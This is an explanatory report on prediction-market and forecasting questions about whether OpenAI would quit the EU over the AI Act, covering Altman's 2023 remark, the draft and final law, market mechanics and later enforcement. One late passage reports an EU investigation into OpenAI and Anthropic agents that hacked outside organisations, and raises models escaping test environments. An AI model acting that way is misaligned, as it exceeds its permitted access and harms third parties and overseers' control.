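# Manifold markets on whether OpenAI would leave the EU over the AI Act (2023)

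## What did Altman say in London, and how did he take it back?

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, said in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. EU politicians accused Altman of blackmail, and on 26 May he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. Users of Manifold, a prediction market site, opened questions on whether OpenAI would leave anyway.

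In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a share pays 100 if OpenAI leaves the EU and nothing if it stays. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% expects to profit by buying below 10 and selling above it. Enough of this trading moves the price to a level that can be read as a probability. Manifold's traders stake play money called mana.

### The AI Act in May 2023

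The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, with a ban on the worst uses, heavy duties for high-risk systems and light transparency rules for certain others, such as chatbots. The great majority of AI systems would face no new duties. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its own version in late 2022. On 11 May 2023, thirteen days before Altman's visit to London, two European Parliament committees adopted a text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the full Parliament was due to vote in mid-June. Parliament and the Council could start negotiating the final law only after that vote.

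The committees had added a set of duties for providers of foundation models, the draft's term for large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. GPT-4 is one. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, went through the new Article 28b, under which a provider would have to:

- show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
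- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for companies that build on the model;
- register the model in an EU database before releasing it there.

Providers of generative models, the kind that produce text or images, would also have to disclose that AI had generated the content, design the model so that it did not produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training. News reports often described that last duty as disclosing any copyrighted material, which is more than the draft required. Some lawmakers had at first wanted to ban copyrighted training material outright, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, and the provisions on generative tools dated from only weeks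 before the vote.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to dislike the disclosure rules. Mukherjee and Coulter's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* reports that the company had declined to disclose GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. The Verge's report, whose text is on downes.ca, added that naming copyrighted sources would invite lawsuits. The picture agency Getty Images was already suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator, over its training data.

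In London, Altman instead raised a worry about the Act's high-risk category. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported for TIME that OpenAI's scepticism centred on this category because the wording at the time might put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in it. Systems in the category would face requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. OpenAI had previously argued that general-purpose systems are not inherently high-risk. The category was understandably awkward for OpenAI, because a law that sorts systems by their uses is hard to apply to a chatbot that people can use for almost anything.

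Altman's fear that GPT-4 would be classed as high-risk was not very well founded on the committees' text. According to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, that text would generally keep foundation models out of the high-risk class unless a provider built them directly into a high-risk system. The committees had also narrowed the class to systems that pose a significant risk of harm. The Council's version gave more cause for concern. According to the European Commission's *Council of EU* notice, it would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones, though only after a later implementing act had settled how. Nobody knew in May which approach would win, so Altman's worry was reasonable, but ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) went too far in presenting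 the high-risk label for GPT-4 as a settled feature of the proposals.

Some lawyers thought the new duties were severe even without that label. Fieldfisher, another law firm, judged that if the draft were already in force, models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately. But it also found the duties so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a provider had broken them, which makes its first claim difficult to assess.

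### The Italian block

ChatGPT had already gone offline in Italy that spring, under a different law. On 30 March 2023, after a data breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of data through ChatGPT in the country. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the decision. The next day, an Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2023) said it was unclear how Italy would block the service nationwide.

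The Garante also objected that ChatGPT had no age check, although OpenAI's terms reserved it for users over 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the press release reproduced in Verlag Dr. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). In April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. The demands, set out in the Garante's *ChatGPT* notice, concerned what OpenAI told people about its use of their data, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for the processing. OpenAI introduced new privacy measures and the service returned.

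So losing ChatGPT in an EU country was a real possibility in May 2023. But the Italian case is a weak precedent for a full exit, because a regulator forced it, it covered one country, and it ended within weeks when OpenAI chose to comply. Google was a closer parallel, since it had chosen to keep its chatbot Bard out of Europe for the time being. The European Conservative's *EU Accuses OpenAI of Blackmail in AI Regulation Feud* interpreted this as a wait-and-see strategy towards the AI Act.

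### From 24 to 26 May

Altman spoke at University College London on Wednesday 24 May, during a world tour to meet developers, students and heads of government. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, reported for Fortune that the event was held in a 985-seat basement auditorium, with a queue down most of a city block and half a dozen people protesting against artificial general intelligence. Altman called for regulation somewhere between the traditional European and American approaches. He also warned against overregulating before anyone knew what shape the technology would take, according to the Associated Press story in Courthouse News.

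Altman seems to have been off stage when he made the remark about leaving. TIME's reporter, Perrigo, was there, and his story that same evening places the remark "on the sidelines" of the event. Kahn's account of the talk does not include it. ITPro reports that Altman said it to the audience, but its article came two days later.

In Perrigo's account, Altman first said that OpenAI would try to comply. He had "a lot" of criticisms of the wording but thought the law was "not inherently flawed", and he said that the subtle details mattered. He then said of the high-risk provisions, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He repeated that OpenAI would try, but said there were "technical limits to what's possible". He gave no date and did not name a requirement that OpenAI would be unable to meet.

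Altman also spoke to Reuters that day, but those remarks were less widely reported. He said the draft "would be over-regulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) includes his next sentence: "They are still talking about it." He also suggested a new definition of general-purpose AI systems, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023). The Decoder understood "pulled back" to mean that lawmakers would withdraw the draft. Altman more likely meant that they would soften it, since he would have had no need to suggest a new definition for a draft he expected to disappear. Either way, on the day he raised the possibility of leaving, he also said he expected the reason for leaving to go away.

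On Thursday 25 May the Financial Times published its own version, in which Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, "but if we can't comply we will cease operating". The Associated Press and The Verge both quote this version. DW gives "cease operations" instead, possibly a translation back from German, since it credits the German agency dpa alongside Reuters. Every version includes the condition about being unable to comply.

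Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner for the internal market, linked to the Financial Times article on Twitter and wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" by claiming that Europe was holding up generative AI. In the same tweet he promoted his AI Pact, a voluntary arrangement to help companies prepare before the law applied. He told Reuters that the rules were there for the security and well-being of citizens and that "this cannot be bargained", according to the version of the story that Rappler carried.

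Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also responded. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP who had worked on the draft, told Reuters that she and her colleagues "shouldn't let ourselves be blackmailed by American companies". She said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, its systems were not fit for the European market. She and Altman both held that a company unable to comply would have no place in the EU, but they differed over whether the law or the company would be at fault. Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian MEP leading Parliament's drafting, contradicted the forecast Altman had given Reuters, saying he saw no "dilution happening anytime soon". He invited Altman to Parliament. Altman had by then cancelled a planned trip to Brussels, according to two unnamed sources in the Reuters story that Daily Sabah ran, and OpenAI did not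 comment.

Altman took back his remarks in a tweet on Friday 26 May. He described a "very productive week of conversations in europe" about how best to regulate AI, and wrote that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

Later reports differ slightly on the dates. SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023) dates the London remark to Thursday, although a SiliconANGLE (2023) story from the day before had correctly dated it to Wednesday. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* dates the tweet to Thursday night, probably because of time zones. The Verge had added the tweet to its story by 5:29 a.m. US Eastern time on Friday, which was late morning in Brussels.

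The tweet took back less than Reuters implied by calling it a reversal, or DW by calling it a U-turn. On Wednesday Altman had not announced a plan to leave, so on Friday he could deny having one without giving up the condition. He did not say that OpenAI would stay whatever the final law contained. Van Sparrentak did not treat the matter as closed. She told Mukherjee and Coulter that she hoped Parliament would keep standing firm, and that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who had also worked on the draft, was glad to be done with "the language of threats and ultimatums".

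### Threat or plain statement

Breton, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky all took Altman's words as pressure on lawmakers, and Reuters itself called them a threat. Lagodinsky suspected that Altman was pushing his agenda in individual capitals. His suspicion was sensible, because national governments would negotiate the final text through the Council, and Altman had spent the week meeting the leaders of France, Spain, Poland and Germany. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, found it "no surprise" that the comments came while lawmakers were working through their proposals. The Conference Board, a business research group, likewise presented an interview with its economist Rémi Bourgeot as a discussion of how American AI companies try to shape European rules.

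The Decoder disagreed, arguing that Altman was "just stating the obvious", though people could take it as a threat or a warning. A company that cannot meet the terms of a law has to stop selling or break it, and at least one law firm, Fieldfisher, thought existing models might not be able to comply with the AI Act. Altman apparently agreed with The Decoder. After meeting Altman in San Francisco in June, Breton said Altman had told him the remark "was misinterpreted" and that OpenAI would follow the rules (Mc Mahon and Liboreiro, 2023, *'No one will leave' the EU market because of new AI rules*, Euronews). This is Breton's account, and he had an interest in showing that he had won the argument.

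Altman's statement could have been both true and a form of pressure. The case that it was pressure is stronger, because of the timing, the tour of capitals and the change of definition he wanted. The case that OpenAI faced a hard legal or technical limit would be more convincing if he had said which requirement the company could not meet.

The two camps disagreed less about the likelihood of an actual exit than their language suggests. The Decoder thought that OpenAI had never planned to hand a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Rauer called an exit unlikely because the EU was "economically too important". By late June Breton was telling Euronews that no one would leave, since no company could afford to, which suggests that the May threat was weak as blackmail. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, said on 25 May that he expected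 the final law to be an acceptable compromise. The condition that Altman had set could hardly be met soon, since the AFP story in Malay Mail (2023) put the likely start of the rules at the end of 2025, more than two years away.

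## What did the Manifold questions ask, and how likely did forecasters think an exit was?

The odds Manifold's traders gave an exit are unknown for now, as are the questions' exact wording, trading volumes and resolutions. A search for the 2023 questions under the most likely titles (OpenAI leaving, exiting or pulling out of the EU or Europe) found none of them, though it was not exhaustive. There is better evidence on how Manifold prices behaved that month, how people who wrote similar questions defined leaving, and what forecasters on two other sites expected.

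### What would have counted as leaving

The creator of a Manifold question usually writes the resolution criteria, which define what counts as YES or NO, and later decides the outcome. A creator asking whether OpenAI would leave the EU had to settle many details, such as whether a formal announcement of departure was enough for YES or ChatGPT had to go offline in all 27 member states.

Manifold's *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?*, a later question about a similar threat, counts an official company announcement even if the company later withdraws it. A threat by Elon Musk to leave over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would not count unless one of his companies issued a press release or announcement. Under those rules, Altman's conditional remark in London would probably not have produced a YES, and his tweet two days later would not have affected the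 result. The question's creator also wanted evidence that regulation was the reason for the move, but warned that companies might avoid giving that reason because it could help California argue that they still had a legal connection to the state.

A question's criteria can also be much broader than its title. Manifold's *Will x.com (formerly Twitter) be forced to restrict access to EU users* concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it resolved YES. But a fine of €50 million or more was enough for YES, so X could have met the criteria without restricting anyone's access. Anyone who saw only the title and the result would probably conclude that X had cut Europeans off. The price of an OpenAI question could be misread in the same way without its criteria.

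Authors sometimes clarify a question's criteria after trading has begun. Under Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, a user asked how low OpenAI's stated chance of success would have to be to count as not knowing. A reply, apparently from the author, set the threshold at 70%. Traders who bet before that exchange were betting on a vaguer question.

### How a bet moves the price

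On Manifold, an automated market maker adjusts the price as bets come in, as *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) explains, so a trader does not have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. The market maker uses a formula and a pool of YES and NO shares, where each winning share pays Ṁ1. In the simplest version, the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool, and every bet must leave the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares unchanged.

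Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The price is 50%, and the product of the two share counts is 10,000. Suppose a trader then bets Ṁ50 on NO and pays no fees.

1. The market maker turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, since a pair of one YES and one NO always pays exactly Ṁ1. The pool now holds 150 of each.
2. It gives the trader NO shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 10,000 / 150 = 66.7 NO shares in the pool, so the trader gets 83.3.
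3. The new price of YES is 66.7 / (150 + 66.7), or 30.8%.

The trader has paid about Ṁ0.60 per share and makes a profit of Ṁ33.3 if the answer is NO. In a pool ten times as large, the same Ṁ50 would move the price only from 50% to 47.6%. A Manifold price therefore means little unless the reader knows roughly how much mana was in the pool.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that many reasonable questions on Manifold attract few predictions. It also notes that Manifold promotes personal uses, such as bets on one's own goals, above news and current events.

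Manifold prices could be far off, as another AI question from the same weeks shows. On 20 May 2023, four days before Altman's London visit, a user asked whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, was already preparing one, and Altman was among its signatories. According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, an account written on behalf of the Manifold team, the question opened at 50%, as all Manifold questions did, and traders with no evidence of a statement soon bid it down to 10%. Bets of around Ṁ300, worth about $3, then caused visible spikes, and other traders pushed the price down again after each one.

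Some buyers had seen the statement or heard about it. A few agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares without drawing attention. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but misjudged the timing and lost a sizeable amount of mana. Less than half an hour before CAIS shared the statement on Twitter, the price was still 59%. A signatory who had stayed up refreshing the web page then bought shares until the price reached 92%.

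The same could have happened to a question about OpenAI leaving the EU, but only if someone who knew the company's intentions was trading. One of the insiders said afterwards that "many AI markets on Manifold are heavily insider traded". Without such a trader, the price would have reflected how outsiders interpreted the news reports, which by 26 May included Altman's denial.

Manifold's prices were fairly well calibrated overall, according to an analysis by Vincent Luczkow cited in the same account. He grouped questions by their price halfway through their lives and checked how often each group resolved YES. In a well-calibrated market, questions priced at 10% resolve YES about 10% of the time. But calibration across many questions is weak evidence that the price was accurate on one that only a handful of people traded.

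### Why an unlikely event rarely trades at zero

Even if every trader had been sure that OpenAI would stay, the market price of a YES share would probably not have fallen to zero. When YES trades at 3%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.97 and pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves NO, a gain of about 3% that may take a year or more to arrive. A trader can sell earlier, but makes a profit only if the YES price has fallen further. Someone who puts the true chance of an exit at 1% expects to gain Ṁ0.02 per share. Most traders can use their mana better on questions that resolve sooner.

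It also takes much less mana to push a low price up than to push it back down. In the example pool, moving the price from 50% to 3% takes about Ṁ469 of bets on NO. A single Ṁ16 bet on YES then raises it to 10%. To return it to 3%, someone has to bet Ṁ269 on NO, for a profit of about Ṁ16 once the question resolves NO. So a small question about a dramatic event can have a price of a few per cent even if nearly all its traders think the event will not happen.

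### Two conditions for an exit

Altman had tied leaving to being unable to comply, so a forecaster could split the problem in two:

chance of exit = chance that OpenAI cannot comply × chance that it leaves if it cannot comply

As a made-up example, if there is a 10% chance that OpenAI cannot comply and a 30% chance that it leaves in that case, the chance of both is 10% × 30% = 3%.

This split helps in judging that week's news. Taken literally, Altman's remark in London raises the 30% to 100%. That raises the chance of an exit to only 10%, because the remark didn't make the law harder to obey. His prediction to Reuters that lawmakers would pull the draft back was a reason to lower the 10%, and Tudorache's denial was a reason to raise it. The tweet about having no plans to leave is mostly evidence about the 30%.

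That 30% figure should probably stay well below 100% regardless of what Altman said, because a company that cannot meet a requirement can change its product, withdraw a single model, ask for more time or fight the regulator in court before it leaves the EU market.

Strict rules would also not prove that OpenAI could not comply, since a company can find a rule costly and still be able to follow it. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a narrower question, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and the question resolved Yes. Rules of some kind were a precondition for the trouble Altman described.

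The formula leaves out exits for other reasons, such as a privacy order or a commercial decision. In this example, OpenAI has a 90% chance of being able to comply. If it would still leave in 0.5% of those cases, the total rises from 3% to about 3.5%. The deadline matters more, because OpenAI had little reason to leave before the AI Act applied, which was still years away. If only a tenth of the 3% fell before the end of 2023, a question with that deadline should have traded near 0.3%, though the price would have been unlikely to fall that low for the reasons above.

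### Forecasts on Metaculus and INFER

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading shares. *Will OpenAI's ChatGPT be generally available in the European Union* (2023) opened there on 26 May 2023, the day of Altman's tweet, and concerned whether ChatGPT would be available in the EU on 30 June 2024. The final forecast, from 144 forecasters, was 99%, and the question resolved Yes on 12 July 2024.

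The 99% is the final figure, from late June 2024, when a forecaster only had to check whether ChatGPT still worked in the EU. Forecasters may have been almost as confident in May 2023, but we can't tell from this figure.

INFER, another forecasting site, now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, asked a different question in *Will a country ban or take regulatory actions that ultimately block access* (2023). The question opened on 1 June 2023 and covered the period to 31 October. Its background note described the Italian block and said that Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating OpenAI, while regulators in Germany, France, Ireland and Spain were considering similar steps. The question would resolve Yes only if a country was removed from OpenAI's list of supported countries because of new regulatory or legislative action. A block on either ChatGPT or the API, which lets other companies'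 software use the models, was enough. Temporary bans and binding EU-wide rules counted, but decisions OpenAI made for other reasons did not.

The final crowd forecast was 2.72% for Yes. The question drew 184 forecasters, who made 675 forecasts in total. The site's older questions averaged 60 forecasters.

The Metaculus question was about ChatGPT's availability on one day, whatever the cause, and the INFER question was about government action within five months. Neither is the same as asking whether OpenAI would leave the EU. The table applies the INFER criteria and the plain meaning of the Metaculus title to hypothetical cases.

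| Invented case | Has OpenAI left the EU? | Is ChatGPT available in the EU on 30 June 2024? | Did regulators block access between June and October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT for two weeks in September 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada bans the API in July 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI leaves in August 2023 in protest at the draft AI Act and returns in the spring | Yes, for a time | Yes | Probably not, since no law or order was yet in force |
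| OpenAI leaves in January 2024 and stays away | Yes | No | No |

The 2.72% covers far more places than the EU, since a ban in Canada would have counted, so the chance of a block in the EU alone should have been lower. But the INFER question left out most of what Altman had been talking about, which was a company's own decision to leave, and the period it covered ended long before the AI Act could apply. The Metaculus question fits his remark better because it covers departures for any reason, though it would not have counted an exit that OpenAI reversed before the end of June 2024.

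Some of the individual forecasts behind the crowd figures were odd. One user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative put Yes at 85% and could "certainly see some luddite European nation doing this". Another put it at 100%, apparently because they thought China would probably impose a ban. China was not among OpenAI's supported countries, so a Chinese ban would not have counted. Both users had forecast on only six questions. Forecasts like these, if never revised, may help explain why the crowd still put Yes at nearly 3% at the end.

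### Google's delay with Bard

Metaculus also asked *When will Google Bard be generally available in the European Union?* (2023). The question opened on the same day as the ChatGPT question, and only ten people made a forecast. Their final median was 25 July 2023, with the middle half of the probability between 12 July and 7 November. They gave a 1.3% chance that Bard would still be unavailable in the EU after June 2025.

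Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. AFP's *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil* (2023) reports that Google had planned a June release there but postponed it after queries from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which deals with many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The delay AFP describes was about privacy, and lawmakers were still working on the AI Act when Bard launched. Both facts count against the view, held by some in May, that Google was waiting to see the outcome of the Act.

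Google's delay of Bard's EU launch showed that a large company would hold back a product from the whole EU over a regulator's concerns, at least for a few weeks. That made a temporary gap in ChatGPT's availability easier to imagine. It was weaker evidence for a permanent exit, because Google had no European Bard users to lose, while OpenAI would have been cutting off existing customers.

### Scoring the forecasts

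The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The final Metaculus forecast on ChatGPT scores (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001. Taking No as the outcome, INFER's final crowd forecast scores (0.0272 − 0)², or about 0.0007. The user who answered 85% would score 0.72, and the one who answered 100% would score 1, the worst possible. The Bard question has no simple Brier score because its forecasters were predicting a date.

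Both crowd scores are excellent, but they come from forecasts made when the answers were nearly known. They also don't show that Metaculus beat INFER, because the two platforms asked different questions. A fairer test would score each crowd's forecasts from early June 2023.

Even that test would measure skill poorly, because staying was the easy prediction. If OpenAI stays, a forecaster who gave an exit a 3% chance in May 2023 scores 0.0009, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. Somebody who answers 0% to every alarming question without reading it scores a perfect 0 and beats both. If the true chance was 3%, that person would beat the well-informed forecaster who said 3% in 97 cases out of 100 and do very badly in the other three.

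A NO resolution only slightly favours a forecaster who said 3% over one who said 10%. They gave NO a 97% and a 90% chance respectively, so the result shifts the odds between them by a factor of 0.97 / 0.90, or about 1.08. Shifting those odds by a factor of ten would take 31 independent questions like this one, all resolving NO.

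## What did OpenAI do in the EU afterwards, and does that settle the questions as NO?

OpenAI never left the EU, and it was still launching products there in December 2026. Any question about whether it would leave by a date that has since passed should therefore resolve NO, unless the criteria counted something much smaller than leaving. But the AI Act's duties for models such as GPT-4 began to apply only in August 2025, so questions that closed before then ended too early to test what Altman had said.

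### OpenAI's presence since 2023

In September 2023, less than four months after the London remark, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, where it planned to hire for operations, trust and safety, sales, security engineering and legal work. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* counted only nine vacancies, several of them for lawyers and privacy staff, and noted that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had said Dublin would not be the European headquarters. Fortune took the office as a sign that Altman had given up threats for engagement. It also mentioned that a company without an EU headquarters can face privacy cases in any member state.

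People in the EU who use ChatGPT now have a contract with an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* names it as the provider for residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). British users have a contract with an American company instead. The terms are good evidence that OpenAI operates in the EU, but not that it has committed to staying, since OpenAI expressly does not promise to offer its services forever.

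In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary framework that helps developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* said that signing depended on the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approving the existing version. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) says the company did sign and was the first American AI lab to do so. The company's help page, OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, supports this because it has a form for complaints about OpenAI's compliance with the Code's copyright chapter, which a company that had not signed would be unlikely to need. In July 2026 OpenAI also set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

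ChatGPT's business subscriptions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose sixfold in a year, with much of the growth in Europe, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Europe Business Growing Even As Bloc Shuns US Tech* (2025). In January 2026 OpenAI announced €500,000 in grants for work on young people's safety and a programme to train 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses in five EU countries and the UK.

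ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. That is far above the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act imposes extra duties, and on 31 August the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must comply by the end of December or risk fines of up to 6% of its global revenue. OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

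### What changed between the draft and the final law

The final AI Act replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and gave these models their own chapter, separate from the rules on high-risk systems. GPT-4 is therefore not high-risk in itself. The high-risk category mostly covers systems meant for particular uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, so a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 can still be high-risk.

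The final law also gives developers of all general-purpose models basic duties, and adds more for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it above that threshold.

| Subject | Committees' draft, May 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
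| Risks | Providers of all foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Only providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Training content | Providers of generative models publish a summary of the copyrighted data | Providers of all general-purpose models publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy |
| Documentation | Technical documents, and instructions for companies that build on the model | Largely the same |
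| Energy | Meet sustainability standards | Document known or estimated energy use |
| Registration | Register the model in an EU database | Notify the Commission if a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold |
| Security and incidents | Appropriate cybersecurity for all foundation models | Cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents for systemic-risk models |

These changes helped makers of small models more than they helped OpenAI, whose leading models belong in the upper tier. The Act still requires disclosure about training data, the duty OpenAI had the clearest commercial reason to dislike, and the requirement now extends beyond copyrighted material. OpenAI publishes the required summaries, so it has been able to meet at least this duty, although a summary reveals much less than a list of works would.

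### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI had been trying to keep its models out of the high-risk category for almost a year before Altman spoke in London. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk.

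That September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper. It argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also asked for several changes:

- It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its output could pass for human work.
- It wanted some uses in education and employment exempted, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.
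- It wanted to be able to update its models quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said "they got what they asked for".

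That is true of these points, but the documents do not establish that OpenAI's lobbying caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for a lighter burden on large AI providers. OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but the text was Parliament's, and Perrigo did not trace any amendment to the paper. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it to write the paper. TIME also called Parliament's version the final text, although Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council.

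The documents show that the concern Altman voiced about the high-risk category was an established company position, so he was probably sincere. They also strengthen the case that he was applying pressure, because the company had been asking officials for changes on this point.

### When the duties began to apply

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023. The rest of the timetable is spread over four years:

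- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act entered into force, but most of its duties did not yet apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems are due to begin, with those for systems built into regulated products following on 2 August 2028.

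For a year from August 2025, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission could investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only after that year, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

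The main high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. Separately, Article 111 of the Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including GPT-4, into compliance.

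A Manifold question on whether OpenAI would leave by the end of 2023 or 2024 would have closed before OpenAI had to meet any of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A NO would be equally consistent with OpenAI being able to comply and with OpenAI leaving as soon as it failed to. The question could test only whether OpenAI would leave early, in protest or in anticipation, which Altman had not threatened to do.

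A question open until the end of 2025 would have been slightly more informative, since it would have covered five months in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine anyone. The high-risk rules, which Altman complained about in London, still do not apply in December 2026. That matters less than it would have under some earlier drafts, because the final law regulates general-purpose models separately.

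### The first months of enforcement

The months since August 2026 are a better test, because the Commission has begun to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

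On 11 September, a reporter asked the Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The same month, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the AI Act, but notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

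By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

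On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots, an always-on AI assistant, to consumers in the EEA, Britain and Switzerland for the first time (송, 2026, *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다*, on the Korean site Wikitree). This is decent evidence that OpenAI will not leave at the first sign of enforcement. But requests for information are easy to tolerate, and a large fine or a recall would give the company a much stronger reason to leave.

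### What would count as leaving

Some OpenAI products have reached the EU late, but these delays do not count as leaving and would not justify a YES, because ChatGPT and the company's other services remained available throughout. The best-known case is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Manifold's *Which region gets Sora access first by June 1st, 2025* asked whether the EU or the UK would get it first, and a commenter reported that both had got it at the same time. The question had no option for a tie, and its description gave the deadline as 8 June instead of 1 June.

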